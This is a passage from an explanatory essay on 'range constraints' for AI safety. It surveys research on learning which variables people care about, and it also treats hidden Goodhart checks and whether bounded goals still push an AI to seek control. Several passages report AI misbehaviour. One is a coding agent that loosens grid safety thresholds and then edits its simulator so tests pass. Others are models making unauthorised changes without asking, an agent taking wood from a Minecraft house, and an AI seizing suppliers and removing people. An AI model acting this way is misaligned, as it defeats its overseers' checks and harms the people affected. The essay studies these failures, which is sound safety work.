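An AI can also ask people directly. Zhang and colleagues designed a robot that has to turn off a switch without upsetting its user. The robot asks fewer questions by working out which features could affect its plan.

1. It plans as if it could change everything. The quickest path crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. It plans again without touching the carpet. The new path moves a box and opens a door, so it adds both.
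3. It keeps forbidding combinations of the relevant features and planning again until nothing new appears. This adds a second box. A third box and another door never come up, so the robot never asks about them.

Four relevant features have 16 possible combinations, but the robot can skip 11 of them because a plan it has already found would still be best.

If the robot can ask about only a few features, it chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, the most it could lose by not having asked a different one. Suppose a route known to be safe takes 20 minutes, the carpet route takes 5 and the door route takes 10, and the robot can ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits and the door would have been fine, so it loses 10 minutes by taking the safe route. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is off limits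 and the carpet would have been fine, and it would lose 15 minutes, so it asks about the carpet.

In 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each, the algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. A simpler method, which adds features to the question greedily, often did just as well when the robot could ask about very few features. It did worst compared with the algorithm when the robot could ask about four of the ten features.

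*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* covers a robot that knows of no safe plan. In one example, two routes share a feature, and each also has a feature of its own. There is a 50 per cent chance that the user will permit the shared feature and a 60 per cent chance for each of the others. A robot that asks first about one of the features most likely to be allowed needs 2.24 questions on average. If it asks first about the shared feature, it needs 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes.

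With these methods, the AI would not need to complete its list in advance. It would only have to ask about variables that a promising plan would push out of range. For a household robot, there may be only a handful. But a plan for a national economy could affect millions, and each additional relevant feature can double the number of combinations to check. In rooms with 40 carpets, Zhang and colleagues limited this part of the calculation to five seconds. Their best method still came closest to the smallest possible number of questions.

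Both papers assume that the user understands the features and answers correctly. Armstrong expects questions to work for simple variables, such as whether a heart is beating, but not for complicated ones such as health and well-being. An AI may also phrase its question in a way that makes the user more likely to give permission. The researcher who described Alice's assistant suggested letting the AI request a review but not word the question. People would then examine the AI's internal data with interpretability tools, which translate a system's internal workings into terms people can understand.

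### Teaching a missing variable

An AI can't ask about a variable it can't represent. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) describes a robot arm that carries a mug over a laptop until someone pushes the arm away. If the robot's existing features can't explain the push, it asks the person for *feature traces*, which are sequences of states in which the missing feature steadily decreases. The person might start with the mug directly above the laptop and move it outwards, so that its closeness to the laptop falls with every step.

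A single trace of 20 states orders 190 pairs of states. The robot fits a function to these orderings, adds the function to its features and adjusts its reward. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), people could also teach each feature separately before showing the robot how to combine them. Learning features first reduced the data needed to learn the reward and helped the reward generalise better. Participants taught good features and found the procedure intuitive.

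Traces are well suited to range constraints because a bound depends only on the order of the states, which traces show, and not on the size of the gaps between them, which traces don't show. If the robot's measure of closeness stretches those gaps but keeps the true order, the same states still lie between the same two bounds.

However, the person has to know what is missing. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* treats this as a fair assumption, because the person has just corrected the robot and presumably knows why. That is reasonable for a robot carrying a mug above a laptop, because anyone can foresee the accident, but less reasonable for a harm that becomes visible only years later.

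### Language models as a source of the list

Language models learn from text that mentions far more of what people care about than any set of demonstrations could contain. They may already have the general concept of uncontroversial behaviour that Alice's assistant would need. But the evidence that they could list the variables people care about is still mostly indirect.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to remove false positives. A robot arm carries a coffee mug in a space with a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. GPT-4o reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. Training then penalises the reward model if its output changes when an irrelevant number changes. If the instruction is only "Stay away", GPT-5 works out what the demonstrator was avoiding by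 comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. The method performed up to 15 per cent better than earlier methods that combine language with demonstrations, and used up to 4.7 times less data.

But the range proposal needs a model to identify what people would mind whatever the task is, so relevance to an instruction is the wrong test for a list of range constraints. When the instruction is about the laptop, the correct answer is that the person's position is irrelevant, even though the person would mind being hit.

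A prompt in *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) comes closer. It has a language model play someone who has just noticed that a household robot moved an object, such as a laptop to the sofa, and decide what that person would do about it. Whether someone would undo a change is a good practical test of whether they mind it. However, the model also receives a complete list of what the person plans to do for about the next two hours, which a real robot would rarely have. The simulated reactions also need to be compared with real people's reactions before they can be used as evidence of what real people would mind.

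Tests of how language models act are less encouraging. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, every model had standing instructions to ask a clarifying question if a request was ambiguous. On ambiguous tasks, the models still made a change without asking in 38.8 per cent of runs, ranging from 20 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2.

On tasks with a clear request, the models made unauthorised changes in 8.4 per cent of runs. They did so most often where extra work could look helpful, such as adding a comment to an internal ticket after replying to a customer about the same outage. Across all tasks, the rate was 22.1 per cent when the item belonged to a connected structure, such as a recurring series of meetings, and 9.4 per cent when it was largely unconnected to other items.

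These figures don't measure whether the models could have identified what the user would object to. A model might know that a comment was unwelcome and add it anyway. In that case, an accurate list would help only if something else enforced it. Training may not easily fix the habit of guessing. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of its trained variants learned to ask on new tasks with an ambiguous contact. It cites earlier work that attributes guessing to next-word training, which teaches a model to fill in a missing detail instead of asking for it.

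Even an accurate model could become unreliable once an optimiser searches for plans that the model will approve. Suppose a language model wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. If the AI considers 10,000 harmful plans that would raise its score, about ten will pass. The AI could reduce this risk by having the model list the variables people care about before planning starts, so that the AI can't search for plans that the model misjudges.

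The list would still need to be very accurate. Suppose a plan would change 10,000 variables, people care about 100 of them, and the model classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It would list 95 variables that people care about and 495 that they don't. People could remove all the false positives by answering 590 questions instead of 10,000. But nobody would ask them about the five valued variables the model missed, so the AI could push those to any value that helped with its task.

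## Valued variables that nobody listed

If a list misses five out of 100 valued variables, the resemblance clause may still cover some of them, so the omission isn't necessarily dangerous. How many it covers depends on what counts as resemblance, and some valued variables resemble nothing on the list.

### Pressure on the neighbours

If an AI's list includes keeping a patient's heart beating but nothing else about the patient's health, the easiest way to comply might be a pacemaker and a ventilator, with no physiotherapy or conversation. This is another case of the nearest unblocked strategy, since the plan satisfies the bound but defeats its purpose.

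Limiting how far an AI can change one variable can also lead it to change the unprotected ones more. Suppose an AI must save 120 hours of work a week on a hospital ward by cutting the time staff spend feeding patients, washing them, turning them in bed or talking to them. The more hours it has cut from a task, the harder it is to cut another. Without any limits, it therefore cuts 30 from each. If the list protects only feeding, the AI cuts 40 hours from each of the other three tasks. If the list protects everything except talking, the AI cuts all 120 hours from talking.

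This extra harm comes from AIs that stop at a target, which are otherwise safer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 implies that an AI that optimises completely drives every omitted variable to its minimum anyway, so the problem doesn't arise there.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes.

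Engineers who noticed this could add the thresholds to the list, but the agent might then recalibrate the sensors. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they find it, but there are too many possible failures to find and exclude in advance. A resemblance clause would help only if it grouped the sensors' calibration with the thresholds.

### What counts as resemblance

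The simplest definition is statistical. Two variables resemble each other if they rise and fall together in the AI's data. Heartbeat and health do, so a bound on one would extend to the other. But it would also extend to many variables that nobody cares about. The definition also misses the cyclist from the airport example. Passengers and cyclists are mostly injured on different trips, so the two kinds of injury may hardly correlate.

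Perfect correlation causes a different problem, which Armstrong described on AXRP. In his example, each image shows a digit above a copy of itself, such as a 0 above a 0. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A computer could instead use the upper-left curve of the top digit, or any other fragment that identifies the image. Which features are worth separating depends on what the AI sees later. If it encounters many images with a 0 above a 1, it should separate top from bottom. If it encounters digits in which only the left half has changed, it should separate left from right.

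These later images don't need labels, so an AI could learn from ordinary observation which of its correlated variables can vary separately. In a hospital, it would see gravely ill patients whose hearts are beating, and could conclude that a bound on heartbeat doesn't protect health.

Grouping variables by their common causes works better than grouping them by correlation. Passengers and cyclists both get hurt in collisions, so an AI that understood collisions would group the two kinds of injury even if its records contained no injured cyclist. Grouping by common causes fails when the AI can change one variable directly. For example, a pacemaker keeps the heart beating without improving the things that normally keep both the heart and the rest of the body healthy.

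The AI could also ask people which things seem similar to them. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, showed people three movements of a robot and had them pick the two most similar. They reasoned that people will judge two movements similar if the features that matter are similar, even when the movements look different, and will judge them different if even one of those features differs. Unlike the feature traces described earlier, these questions don't require anyone to name a feature or teach it separately.

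The robot converts each movement into a short list of numbers and adjusts the conversion to fit the answers. If A and P are the similar pair and N is the odd one out, it tries to minimise

> max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0),

where d is the squared distance between two lists of numbers and α is a margin. Suppose α is 1, d(A, P) is 1 and d(A, N) is 1.5. The loss is 0.5, and it reaches zero once d(A, N) is at least 2. The robot repeats the calculation with P in the place of A.

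In one simulation, 2,037 numbers described each movement of a robot arm, but the simulated person cared about only four features: the arm's distances from the table, a laptop and a person, and whether it held things upright. The method captured such features better than methods that learned without human input and methods that learned from people's preferences about whole tasks.

The improvement with real users was statistically significant but much smaller. Bobu and colleagues attribute this partly to an interface that made the movements hard to compare. Some participants also struggled to weigh one feature against another, so their answers may have reflected what they preferred as well as what they found similar.

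These questions are useful for the range proposal because they filter out variables that don't matter to people. However, people can compare only what differs between the examples. If the passengers survive in all three examples, no answer will reveal that survival matters.

### How wide a margin

Under any of these definitions, someone has to choose how much resemblance is enough. Suppose an AI gives every unlisted variable a resemblance score. People care about 100 of these variables, which have an average score of 0.6, and nobody cares about the other 10,000, which have an average of 0.3. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15.

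| Lowest score that earns a bound | Valued variables missed | Unvalued variables bounded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50 | 230 |
| 0.45 | 16 | 1,590 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 5,000 |
| 0.25 | Just under 1 | 6,300 |

To miss fewer than one valued variable on average, the AI has to restrict about 63 per cent of the variables that nobody cares about. That might leave it with no useful plan. But in the recommender example, missing one variable was enough to ruin the outcome when the things people valued couldn't replace one another.

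A compromise is to loosen the bounds as the resemblance weakens. A variable that closely resembles a listed one would have to stay in its current range, while one that resembles it only weakly could move several times as far. Since the danger comes from extreme values, even a loose bound removes much of the danger, and it blocks less work than a tight one.

### Variables that never changed

Thousands of normal airport trips contain no deaths, so the passengers' survival never varies in the AI's data. Its correlation with any other variable is therefore undefined, because the formula divides by survival's standard deviation, which is zero. Choosing a bound for survival would be easy, because every observed value is the same, but getting it onto the list of valued variables is hard. Armstrong suggests collecting examples from very different environments, including hypothetical ones, but someone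 then has to think of the right hypothetical.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for a robot to work out what its designer failed to consider. In the paper's example, Alice builds a robot that must reach a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she rewards it for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. In use, the robot encounters lava. Its reward function doesn't penalise lava, so the robot takes the short route straight through it.

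The robot could have avoided this by treating Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants rather than as a definition. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to write a given reward function to the extent that it produces good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote and w a guess at the weights she really has. Then

> P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) ÷ Z(w),

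where φ̃ describes what the robot does in the training environment when it follows w̃, and β measures how good a designer Alice is. Z(w) corrects for guesses that would make every possible behaviour score well. The training environment contains no lava, so the weight on lava has no effect on the result. A strong dislike of lava is as compatible with what Alice wrote as indifference is.

The robot must then plan cautiously. Suppose the route through the lava saves five steps, worth 1 point each, and the robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through. The robot designed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plans for the worst of these weights, −10, so it goes round. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim more generally as choosing actions whose possible rewards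 vary little.

The same method handles correlated variables that stop being correlated. In another test, two sensors identified the terrain and always agreed during training. Later, one sensor classified some cells as grass while the other classified them as the target. A robot that followed its reward function literally might head for these cells. The cautious robot had no way to determine which sensor Alice would want it to rely on, so it went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

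Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps in which 5 per cent of the cells were lava. Their robot entered the lava less often than one that took its reward literally, even when the robot had no lava detector and saw each cell only as 50 numbers.

However, every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it had a good chance of labeling at least one lava cell as the target. A range constraint has the same weakness, because if an AI files a new kind of thing under an old category, every variable it measures may stay in range.

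The caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things, even good ones, so it would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. The robot also needs a reference point against which to judge the worst case. One option is the starting state, which makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is. In preliminary tests, the best reference point was the average of what the robot would have encountered in training, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps. Using this average comes close to a range constraint, since a robot in doubt falls back on familiar values.

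Finally, the method works only if the true reward, or something close to it, is among the rewards the robot considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the true reward to take any form for which the robot can estimate probabilities, but someone still has to specify the possibilities.

An AI under the range proposal could borrow the idea by putting a bound on every variable that never varied in its examples. This would protect the passengers' survival, but it would also freeze an enormous number of variables that only happened to stay constant, such as the car's upholstery. People would have to release these one at a time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expect that follow-up questions to the designer will be essential.

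### New technology and new values

Some variables have no useful current range because the technology behind them doesn't exist yet. In 1920 the atmosphere contained practically no chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and no doctor had prescribed penicillin. An AI that kept both at zero would have prevented the damage to the ozone layer but also the use of penicillin, while an AI that restricted neither would have allowed both.

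The CFCs used in refrigerators are non-toxic and don't burn, so an AI judging by resemblance would have grouped them with some of the safest industrial gases. A bound on skin cancer would have been more useful, because it applies to anything that causes skin cancer, including substances nobody has invented yet. But the AI would have had to predict that CFCs would increase skin cancer by destroying ozone, and chemists didn't work out that process until 1974.

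Forecasts may not settle the matter either. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay on how an advanced AI's motivations might go wrong, argues that nobody can judge a new technology without a view of the future world in which people already use it. Today's concepts may not suit that world. For example, an AI that must keep the human population in range would have to decide whether a simulated human brain counts. Armstrong made a similar point on AXRP, saying that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other species is clear, and that this would have been harder if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers.

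People's values can change too. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, an online question-and-answer session about his company in March 2022, Armstrong gave the example of hospitality. Societies with little trust need it for trade, yet people come to value it for its own sake. A free variable can therefore become a valued one, and a list that was once complete can become incomplete.

In the same session, a questioner asked how an AI could cope with values nobody had taught it. In one example, very stupid people train an AI on an empty room with a chess board by telling it which rooms of this kind are better for them. The AI learns this well and then leaves the room. Its trainers can't review everything it finds outside or understand the concepts it forms, and they believe they have already taught it what matters morally.

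The company replied that an AI that knows value is fragile will behave much more cautiously. The questioner objected that the AI could either pursue the values it knew and risk harming the others, or wait until it knew more. The exchange ends with the questioner asking how long the AI should wait, since there might always be another missing value, and whether the company expected it to list every value that people might have.

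A range constraint is a partial answer, because it lets the AI act before it knows everything people want. But the AI still needs a variable for each thing it must leave alone. If the AI from the chess room has variables only for the positions of the pieces, it can keep them all in range while doing anything outside the room.

### When a concept comes apart

Even a variable on the list can stop protecting what people care about. Armstrong calls this *model splintering*, where the concepts behind a goal break down as the AI's picture of the world changes. In one of his examples on AXRP, the everyday idea of hot and cold days develops into two separate concepts, temperature as a quantity in physics and an account of how heat feels to people. An AI that kept a building's air temperature in range could still leave people cold if it let in a strong draught.

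His remedy is *concept extrapolation*, in which the AI notices the break and extends the old concept to the new situation. He illustrates it with images of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, and unsmiling people with the word "sad". At first the AI has no reason to ask whether the expression or the word matters. Once it can change the words, it can put "happy" on an unsmiling face, so it should then generate both readings as candidates for what people wanted.

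AIs don't do this by default. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, researchers trained agents to reach a coin that was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and still went right.

An AI that has watched videos of happy people faces the same ambiguity on a larger scale. It might conclude that people want more happiness or that they want more such videos, and the second reading fits the training data better. Armstrong thinks the AI would be safer if it pursued both. He believes an AI with a good model of the world wouldn't find it hard to identify the first reading, because the videos have far more to do with real people's happiness than with, say, stock prices. He told AXRP that he hadn't proved this.

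To combine several readings, Armstrong suggests something like adding their logarithms, which favours plans that do reasonably well on all of them. Suppose one plan scores 10 on the first reading and 0.1 on the second, and another scores 4 on both. Adding the scores ranks the first plan higher, by 10.1 to 8. Adding their logarithms ranks plans by the product of their scores, so the second plan ranks higher, by 16 to 1.

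The host, Daniel Filan, objected that some interpretations of a person's values contradict each other. The same data could fit someone who always wants a high bank balance and someone who will want a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and no compromise satisfies both. Armstrong replied that the AI should ignore sudden reversals unless the person's behaviour hints at one. He accepted that his method doesn't really work for directly opposed values and called it a placeholder.

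Range constraints work better when a concept has opposite readings. If the AI keeps a person's bank balance within its present bounds, it does little harm whether the person wants more money or less. An AI that can't choose between several readings of a concept can keep all of them in range. This makes the list longer, since 1,000 concepts with three readings each need 3,000 pairs of bounds, and the right reading still has to be among the three.

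*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* is more pessimistic about vague concepts such as "flourishing" and "helpfulness", which are bundles of associations that shift as one learns more. A new option may fit some associations very well and others badly. A person in this situation keeps consulting their own moral reactions until they reach a view. An AI without humanlike social instincts might form a preference almost at random, or reject everything and do nothing.

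The essay adds that people easily overlook this. When they ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they are largely asking whether it seems good to them, so from their own point of view the concept of flourishing always extends correctly. One commenter replied that models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions learned in training. The essay already addresses a similar argument, saying that the internet is full of science fiction, so a strange future that people have already written about is not a real test.

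A range constraint depends less on vague concepts if its variables are physical quantities, such as the oxygen content of the air. But the variables closest to what people care about tend to be the vaguest. Health is harder to measure than the number of broken bones, and flourishing is harder still. Armstrong thinks how well concepts can extend is mostly an experimental question, and at the time of the interview his own experiments had only covered image classification.

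### How much designers would have to convey

Marklund and colleagues argue that patching gaps can't work for a sufficiently capable AI, because its designers would have to give it an impossible amount of information. Their argument compares two kinds of ignorance.

The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the world or about what people want. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. For the energy grid, V₀ is the value of the grid as people run it today. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best expected result of an AI that knows the world but optimises a reward unrelated to what people want. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of a random neural network might rearrange the whole world to do it. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold,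 V†, between these two values.

They measure what the designers convey by the *mutual information* I(r*; r̂), the number of bits that the AI's reward r̂ contains about the true reward r*. If the designers send a message of k bits, such as a record of people's choices between answers, I can't be greater than k. Any minimum for I is therefore also a minimum for the length of the message. Their main theorem gives such a minimum. To perform at V† or better, the AI needs

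> I(r*; r̂) ≥ D ÷ p.

p is the chance that a capable AI could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the worlds it might be in. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities V† and V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results from the unrelated reward. D grows with the number of bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome. Dividing by p allows for outcomes that turn out to be unattainable. If the AI can reach any given outcome only one time in a million, the designers have to identify about a million safe ones.

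Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. Then D is about 4 bits, so the designers must convey at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot for a set of instructions but very little compared with the text used to train a language model.

Marklund and colleagues arrive at a far larger figure. An outcome for their coding agent is a record of everything it will observe, which might take terabytes to specify. They think a contingency plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If many records are safe, picking one out takes far fewer bits than writing it down in full.

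The theorem also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that what people think of one outcome gives the AI no information about what they think of any other, so the AI can't generalise at all. It also assumes that what people want is independent of what the AI can achieve.

A second theorem relaxes the first assumption by sorting outcomes into groups that people value equally. The AI can then generalise perfectly within a group, and p becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues doubt this helps much. In a world without randomness, if the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, the group is no easier to reach than any one of them.

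### Does a range constraint escape the bound?

The theorem still applies if the rule is called a constraint. An AI that maximises M within its bounds behaves like one whose reward equals M inside the bounds and is extremely low outside them, and the theorem covers every reward that depends only on outcomes. Two 32-bit bounds for each of 10,000 variables take up 640,000 bits, far fewer than the 4 billion in the example.

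But the theorem's assumptions fit the range proposal badly. The AI takes its bounds from the present state of the world, which people have arranged partly to suit themselves. Shah and colleagues' robot relied on this when it inferred people's preferences from an intact vase. The AI can therefore learn much of what people want from the world instead of from a message. Marklund and colleagues themselves list learning from the environment as one way to reduce the burden on designers.

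The proposal also treats all outcomes within the current ranges as one large group. The AI can nearly always bring about some normal week, though hardly ever one exact week. If p for this group is close to 1, the minimum in the example falls from 4 billion bits to about 4.

The range proposal avoids the theorem this way only if people find everything in the group about equally acceptable. If the list omits oxygen, the group contains weeks in which every listed variable is normal but everyone suffocates. The theorem therefore doesn't refute the proposal, but the proposal has to assume that the list is nearly complete.

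Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result, which they call *Goldilocks' law*, about AIs that optimise only to a limited degree. They keep the AI's choice of policy close, in KL divergence, to a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and a parameter λ determines how hard the AI optimises. However few bits the designers convey, there is some reward and some λ above zero for which the AI does better than V₀, provided that some of those uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

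The theorem means that a limited AI can be safe and useful with a reward that would be catastrophic in a more capable one. It doesn't give designers a way to find the right λ, and the gain may be very small. Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early. They then deploy the system with fixed parameters, so it may not be explicitly optimising any reward when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such systems are safe.

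### Checks that the planner doesn't see

People can use part of the list to look for gaps in the rest. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* takes the idea from machine learning, where developers withhold some data during training and then test the model on it. The post suggests describing a goal in more ways than necessary and hiding some of the descriptions from the part of the AI that makes plans.

Suppose the goal is hot coffee on the user's desk in five minutes. The hidden checks might require that the building uses normal amounts of energy, water and gas, that the number of people in the house doesn't change, and that everyone nearby spends about as much money as usual. If a plan fails these checks, the AI shuts down.

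Several of these checks are range constraints, but they provide information that ordinary constraints can't. If an AI has designed its plan to satisfy 100 bounds, satisfying them is weak evidence about the variables nobody listed. Passing 20 checks that the AI didn't know about is better evidence. If a bizarre plan has a 20 per cent chance of breaking each hidden bound, and the chances are independent, it will break at least one of the 20 about 99 per cent of the time. If a plan passes all 20, people can be 95 per cent confident that it would push fewer than about 14 per cent of similar variables out of range. This estimate may not hold for the variables that nobody thought of, because they may differ from those that somebody did.

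The checks lose their value if people keep revising the goal until a plan passes. A planner that knows about the checks will also look for ways around them. The post therefore proposes that the AI plan as if its plan would take effect immediately, and acknowledges that the whole scheme depends on this.

One commenter objected that anything that blocks strange plans will also block clever ones. The author replied that the checks should cover only things people really want. Nobody wants their coffee to arrive with a loud noise, so a check on noise wouldn't rule out any plan people would want. But the post also suggests checking that the AI boils the water in the kitchen kettle, which would rule out a better way of making coffee.

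Another commenter said that when someone asked Claude Sonnet to collect wood in the game Minecraft, it took the wood from somebody's house. A hidden check that the number of houses stayed the same would have stopped that plan, even if nobody had thought to tell the planner about houses.

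## Whether an AI that keeps variables in range still seeks control

Even with a complete list of valued variables, range constraints could make an AI more dangerous by giving it a reason to control whatever might disturb those variables. Premise 4 is that the constraints don't do this. Whether that is true depends on whether the AI has to keep the variables in range or only avoid pushing them out.

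### The variance argument

Armstrong gives the example of an AI that makes widgets in a factory. If it has to make as many as possible, it gains from controlling more of the world, because more control lets it make more widgets. The same is true if its target is very high, such as 10,000. A target of 15, which the factory can reach by ordinary means, seems much safer.

Suppose the AI's reward for making v widgets a day is −(v − 15)², so it earns 0 for exactly 15 and less for any other number. Machines break and deliveries arrive late, so the AI can't be sure what v will be. Its expected reward is

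> E[−(v − 15)²] = −(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)².

The AI can make the second term zero by aiming at the right number, but random events still lower its reward through the first term. If average output is 15 with a standard deviation of 2, the expected reward is −4. If the AI reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, the expected reward rises to −0.01.

The AI therefore gains by making output unusually steady. Armstrong argues that an ordinary target for one variable can still push another variable, its variance, to an extreme. The AI might build spare factories, take over its supply chains and remove anyone who could get in the way. That could be most people, since few countries would tolerate a powerful AI that limited their power. In earlier versions of the argument, the AI takes over the world and installs cameras to be certain it has made exactly 15 widgets. Some people find that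 scenario too extreme to be a useful intuition, whereas the variance argument starts from ordinary breakdowns.

Any reward that peaks at 15 penalises variation around it, whether or not it uses a square. But a range constraint suggests a flatter reward, such as 1 for any output from 11 to 19 and 0 otherwise. If output is normally distributed with an average of 15 and a standard deviation of 2, it is in range 95.4 per cent of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 brings this to almost 100 per cent, a gain of about 4.6 percentage points.

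Nearly all of this gain comes from the first improvements. A standard deviation of 1, which better maintenance might achieve, keeps output in range 99.99 per cent of the time. Under the squared reward, reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 would still provide a quarter of the total gain. The flat reward therefore gives the AI much less reason to go beyond careful management, but some reason always remains, because an AI that maximises expected reward will take any gain, however small, if it loses nothing by doing so.

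### When taking control is worth the risk

An attempt to take control usually has some risk of failing. Suppose the AI can try to seize its suppliers. If it succeeds, output becomes almost perfectly steady if the AI wants to keep it in range, or reaches 10,000 widgets a day if the AI wants as many as possible. If it fails, people shut down the factory and output falls to zero. The table shows how likely success must be for the attempt to be worthwhile.

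| What earns the reward | Doing the job normally | If the attempt succeeds | If it fails | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every widget | 15 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.15% |
| Being close to 15 | −4 | −0.01 | −225 | 98.2% |
| Being between 11 and 19 | 0.954 | 1 | 0 | 95.4% |
| Being between 11 and 19 every day for a year | 0.00000004 | 1 | 0 | 0.000004% |

A modest target makes the AI far more cautious because it already has most of what it could gain. This is the best argument for bounded goals. But this caution offers little protection against an AI capable enough to be 99 per cent sure of success. A wider range would help, since with one from 7 to 23 the AI would have to be more than 99.99 per cent sure of success before seeking control.

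The caution disappears in the last row, where the AI earns its reward only if output is in range on all 365 days. It will almost certainly earn nothing by doing its job normally, so it has little to lose by seeking control. Requiring many variables to be in range at once has the same effect. In the earlier example of 100 independent variables, all were in range at once only 0.6 per cent of the time. An AI rewarded only at those times would accept any plan to control all 100 that had more than a 0.6 per cent chance of success. Rewarding it separately for each variable would avoid this.

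An emergency also removes the caution. If the suppliers go on strike and output falls to zero, a failed attempt would leave the AI no worse off, so any chance of success is worth taking under either the squared reward or the flat one.

### Keeping variables in range, or not pushing them out

All these calculations assume that the AI does better when a variable stays in range, whatever might have moved it. A different rule forbids the AI from pushing a variable out of range itself. Under that rule, the AI isn't at fault for a late delivery it didn't cause, and it gains nothing by preventing one.

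The formula for range constraints doesn't depend on who moved a variable, so the variance argument applies to it if it is read literally. Suppose the AI may let output fall outside the range from 11 to 19 at most 1 per cent of the time. Output already falls outside that range 4.6 per cent of the time, so the AI would have to reduce the standard deviation from 2 to about 1.55 before it could do anything else.

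An AI that already satisfies the formula can still benefit from more control. In the recommender example, content diversity had to stay at 6 or more. Suppose diversity varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the AI is allowed to let it fall below 6 in 1 per cent of weeks. The AI has to keep the average at about 7.2. If it could reduce the standard deviation to 0.05, it could lower the average to about 6.1 and use the freed resources to raise revenue.

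A limit on the AI's own effects has a similar loophole if only the total risk counts. Suppose diversity would average 7 without the AI, again with a standard deviation of 0.5, and so fall below 6 in 2.3 per cent of weeks. The AI could reduce the variation and lower the average to 6.1, leaving the total risk at 2.3 per cent. The limit has to apply to each action separately, so that the AI can't offset a new risk by removing another. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment prevents this, because lowering diversity once it is steady adds to the risk.

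The rule also needs a way to decide what the AI caused. A baseline partly solves this, but three kinds of case remain difficult.

- **Several causes.** Two factories, each run by its own AI, share a river that may contain at most 100 units of a pollutant and now contains 85. Each factory would add 10. If each AI assumes that the other will do nothing, both go ahead and the river reaches 105. If each assumes that the other will go ahead, both hold back, although the river could take the waste from one.
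- **Harm that would have happened anyway.** If a rival firm is about to drain a reservoir, an AI that drains it first makes no difference to the water level. A simple comparison with doing nothing would permit this.
- **Other people's choices.** An AI cuts its prices, a competitor closes and 200 people lose their jobs. If the AI is responsible for everything it can foresee other people doing in response, it can hardly take part in an economy. If it is never responsible for their choices, it can persuade someone else to do the damage.

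A limit on the AI's own effects also gives it no reason to protect anyone. It would have no duty to warn people about a flood it hadn't caused. People who want an AI to guard a variable against outside threats must accept some version of the variance argument, because guarding a variable means controlling what disturbs it.

This rule also leaves in place the reasons for seeking control that come from the task itself. An AI that has to make as many widgets as possible still has a reason to take over its suppliers' factories, and the rule would stop it only if the takeover pushed a listed variable out of range. One remedy is to list variables that measure the AI's own power, such as the share of suppliers it owns or the number of decisions that people still make. The AI could then run its own factory without being allowed to acquire the supply chain.

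### Goals modelled on homeostasis

Some researchers think AIs should have goals with target ranges, the design criticised in the variance argument. Their model is *homeostasis*, the process by which living things keep quantities such as body temperature within healthy limits. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta summarise the case in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*. An organism has to balance many needs, and too much of something harms even the need it serves, as when someone overeats. Bounded goals lower the stakes of each objective and should therefore make extreme behaviour less attractive.

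For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as money, they recommend rewards with diminishing returns, so that each further unit is worth less than the last. In both cases, an AI that has enough of one thing does better by turning to another.

The mathematics partly supports this. Suppose an AI has squared penalties on two variables with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, so the average penalties are 4 and 0.25. Halving the first standard deviation would reduce the total average penalty by 3, while eliminating all variation in the second would reduce it by only 0.25, so the AI should work on the less steady variable. Perfect control over both would reduce the total by 4.25, whereas a maximiser's possible gain has no such limit.

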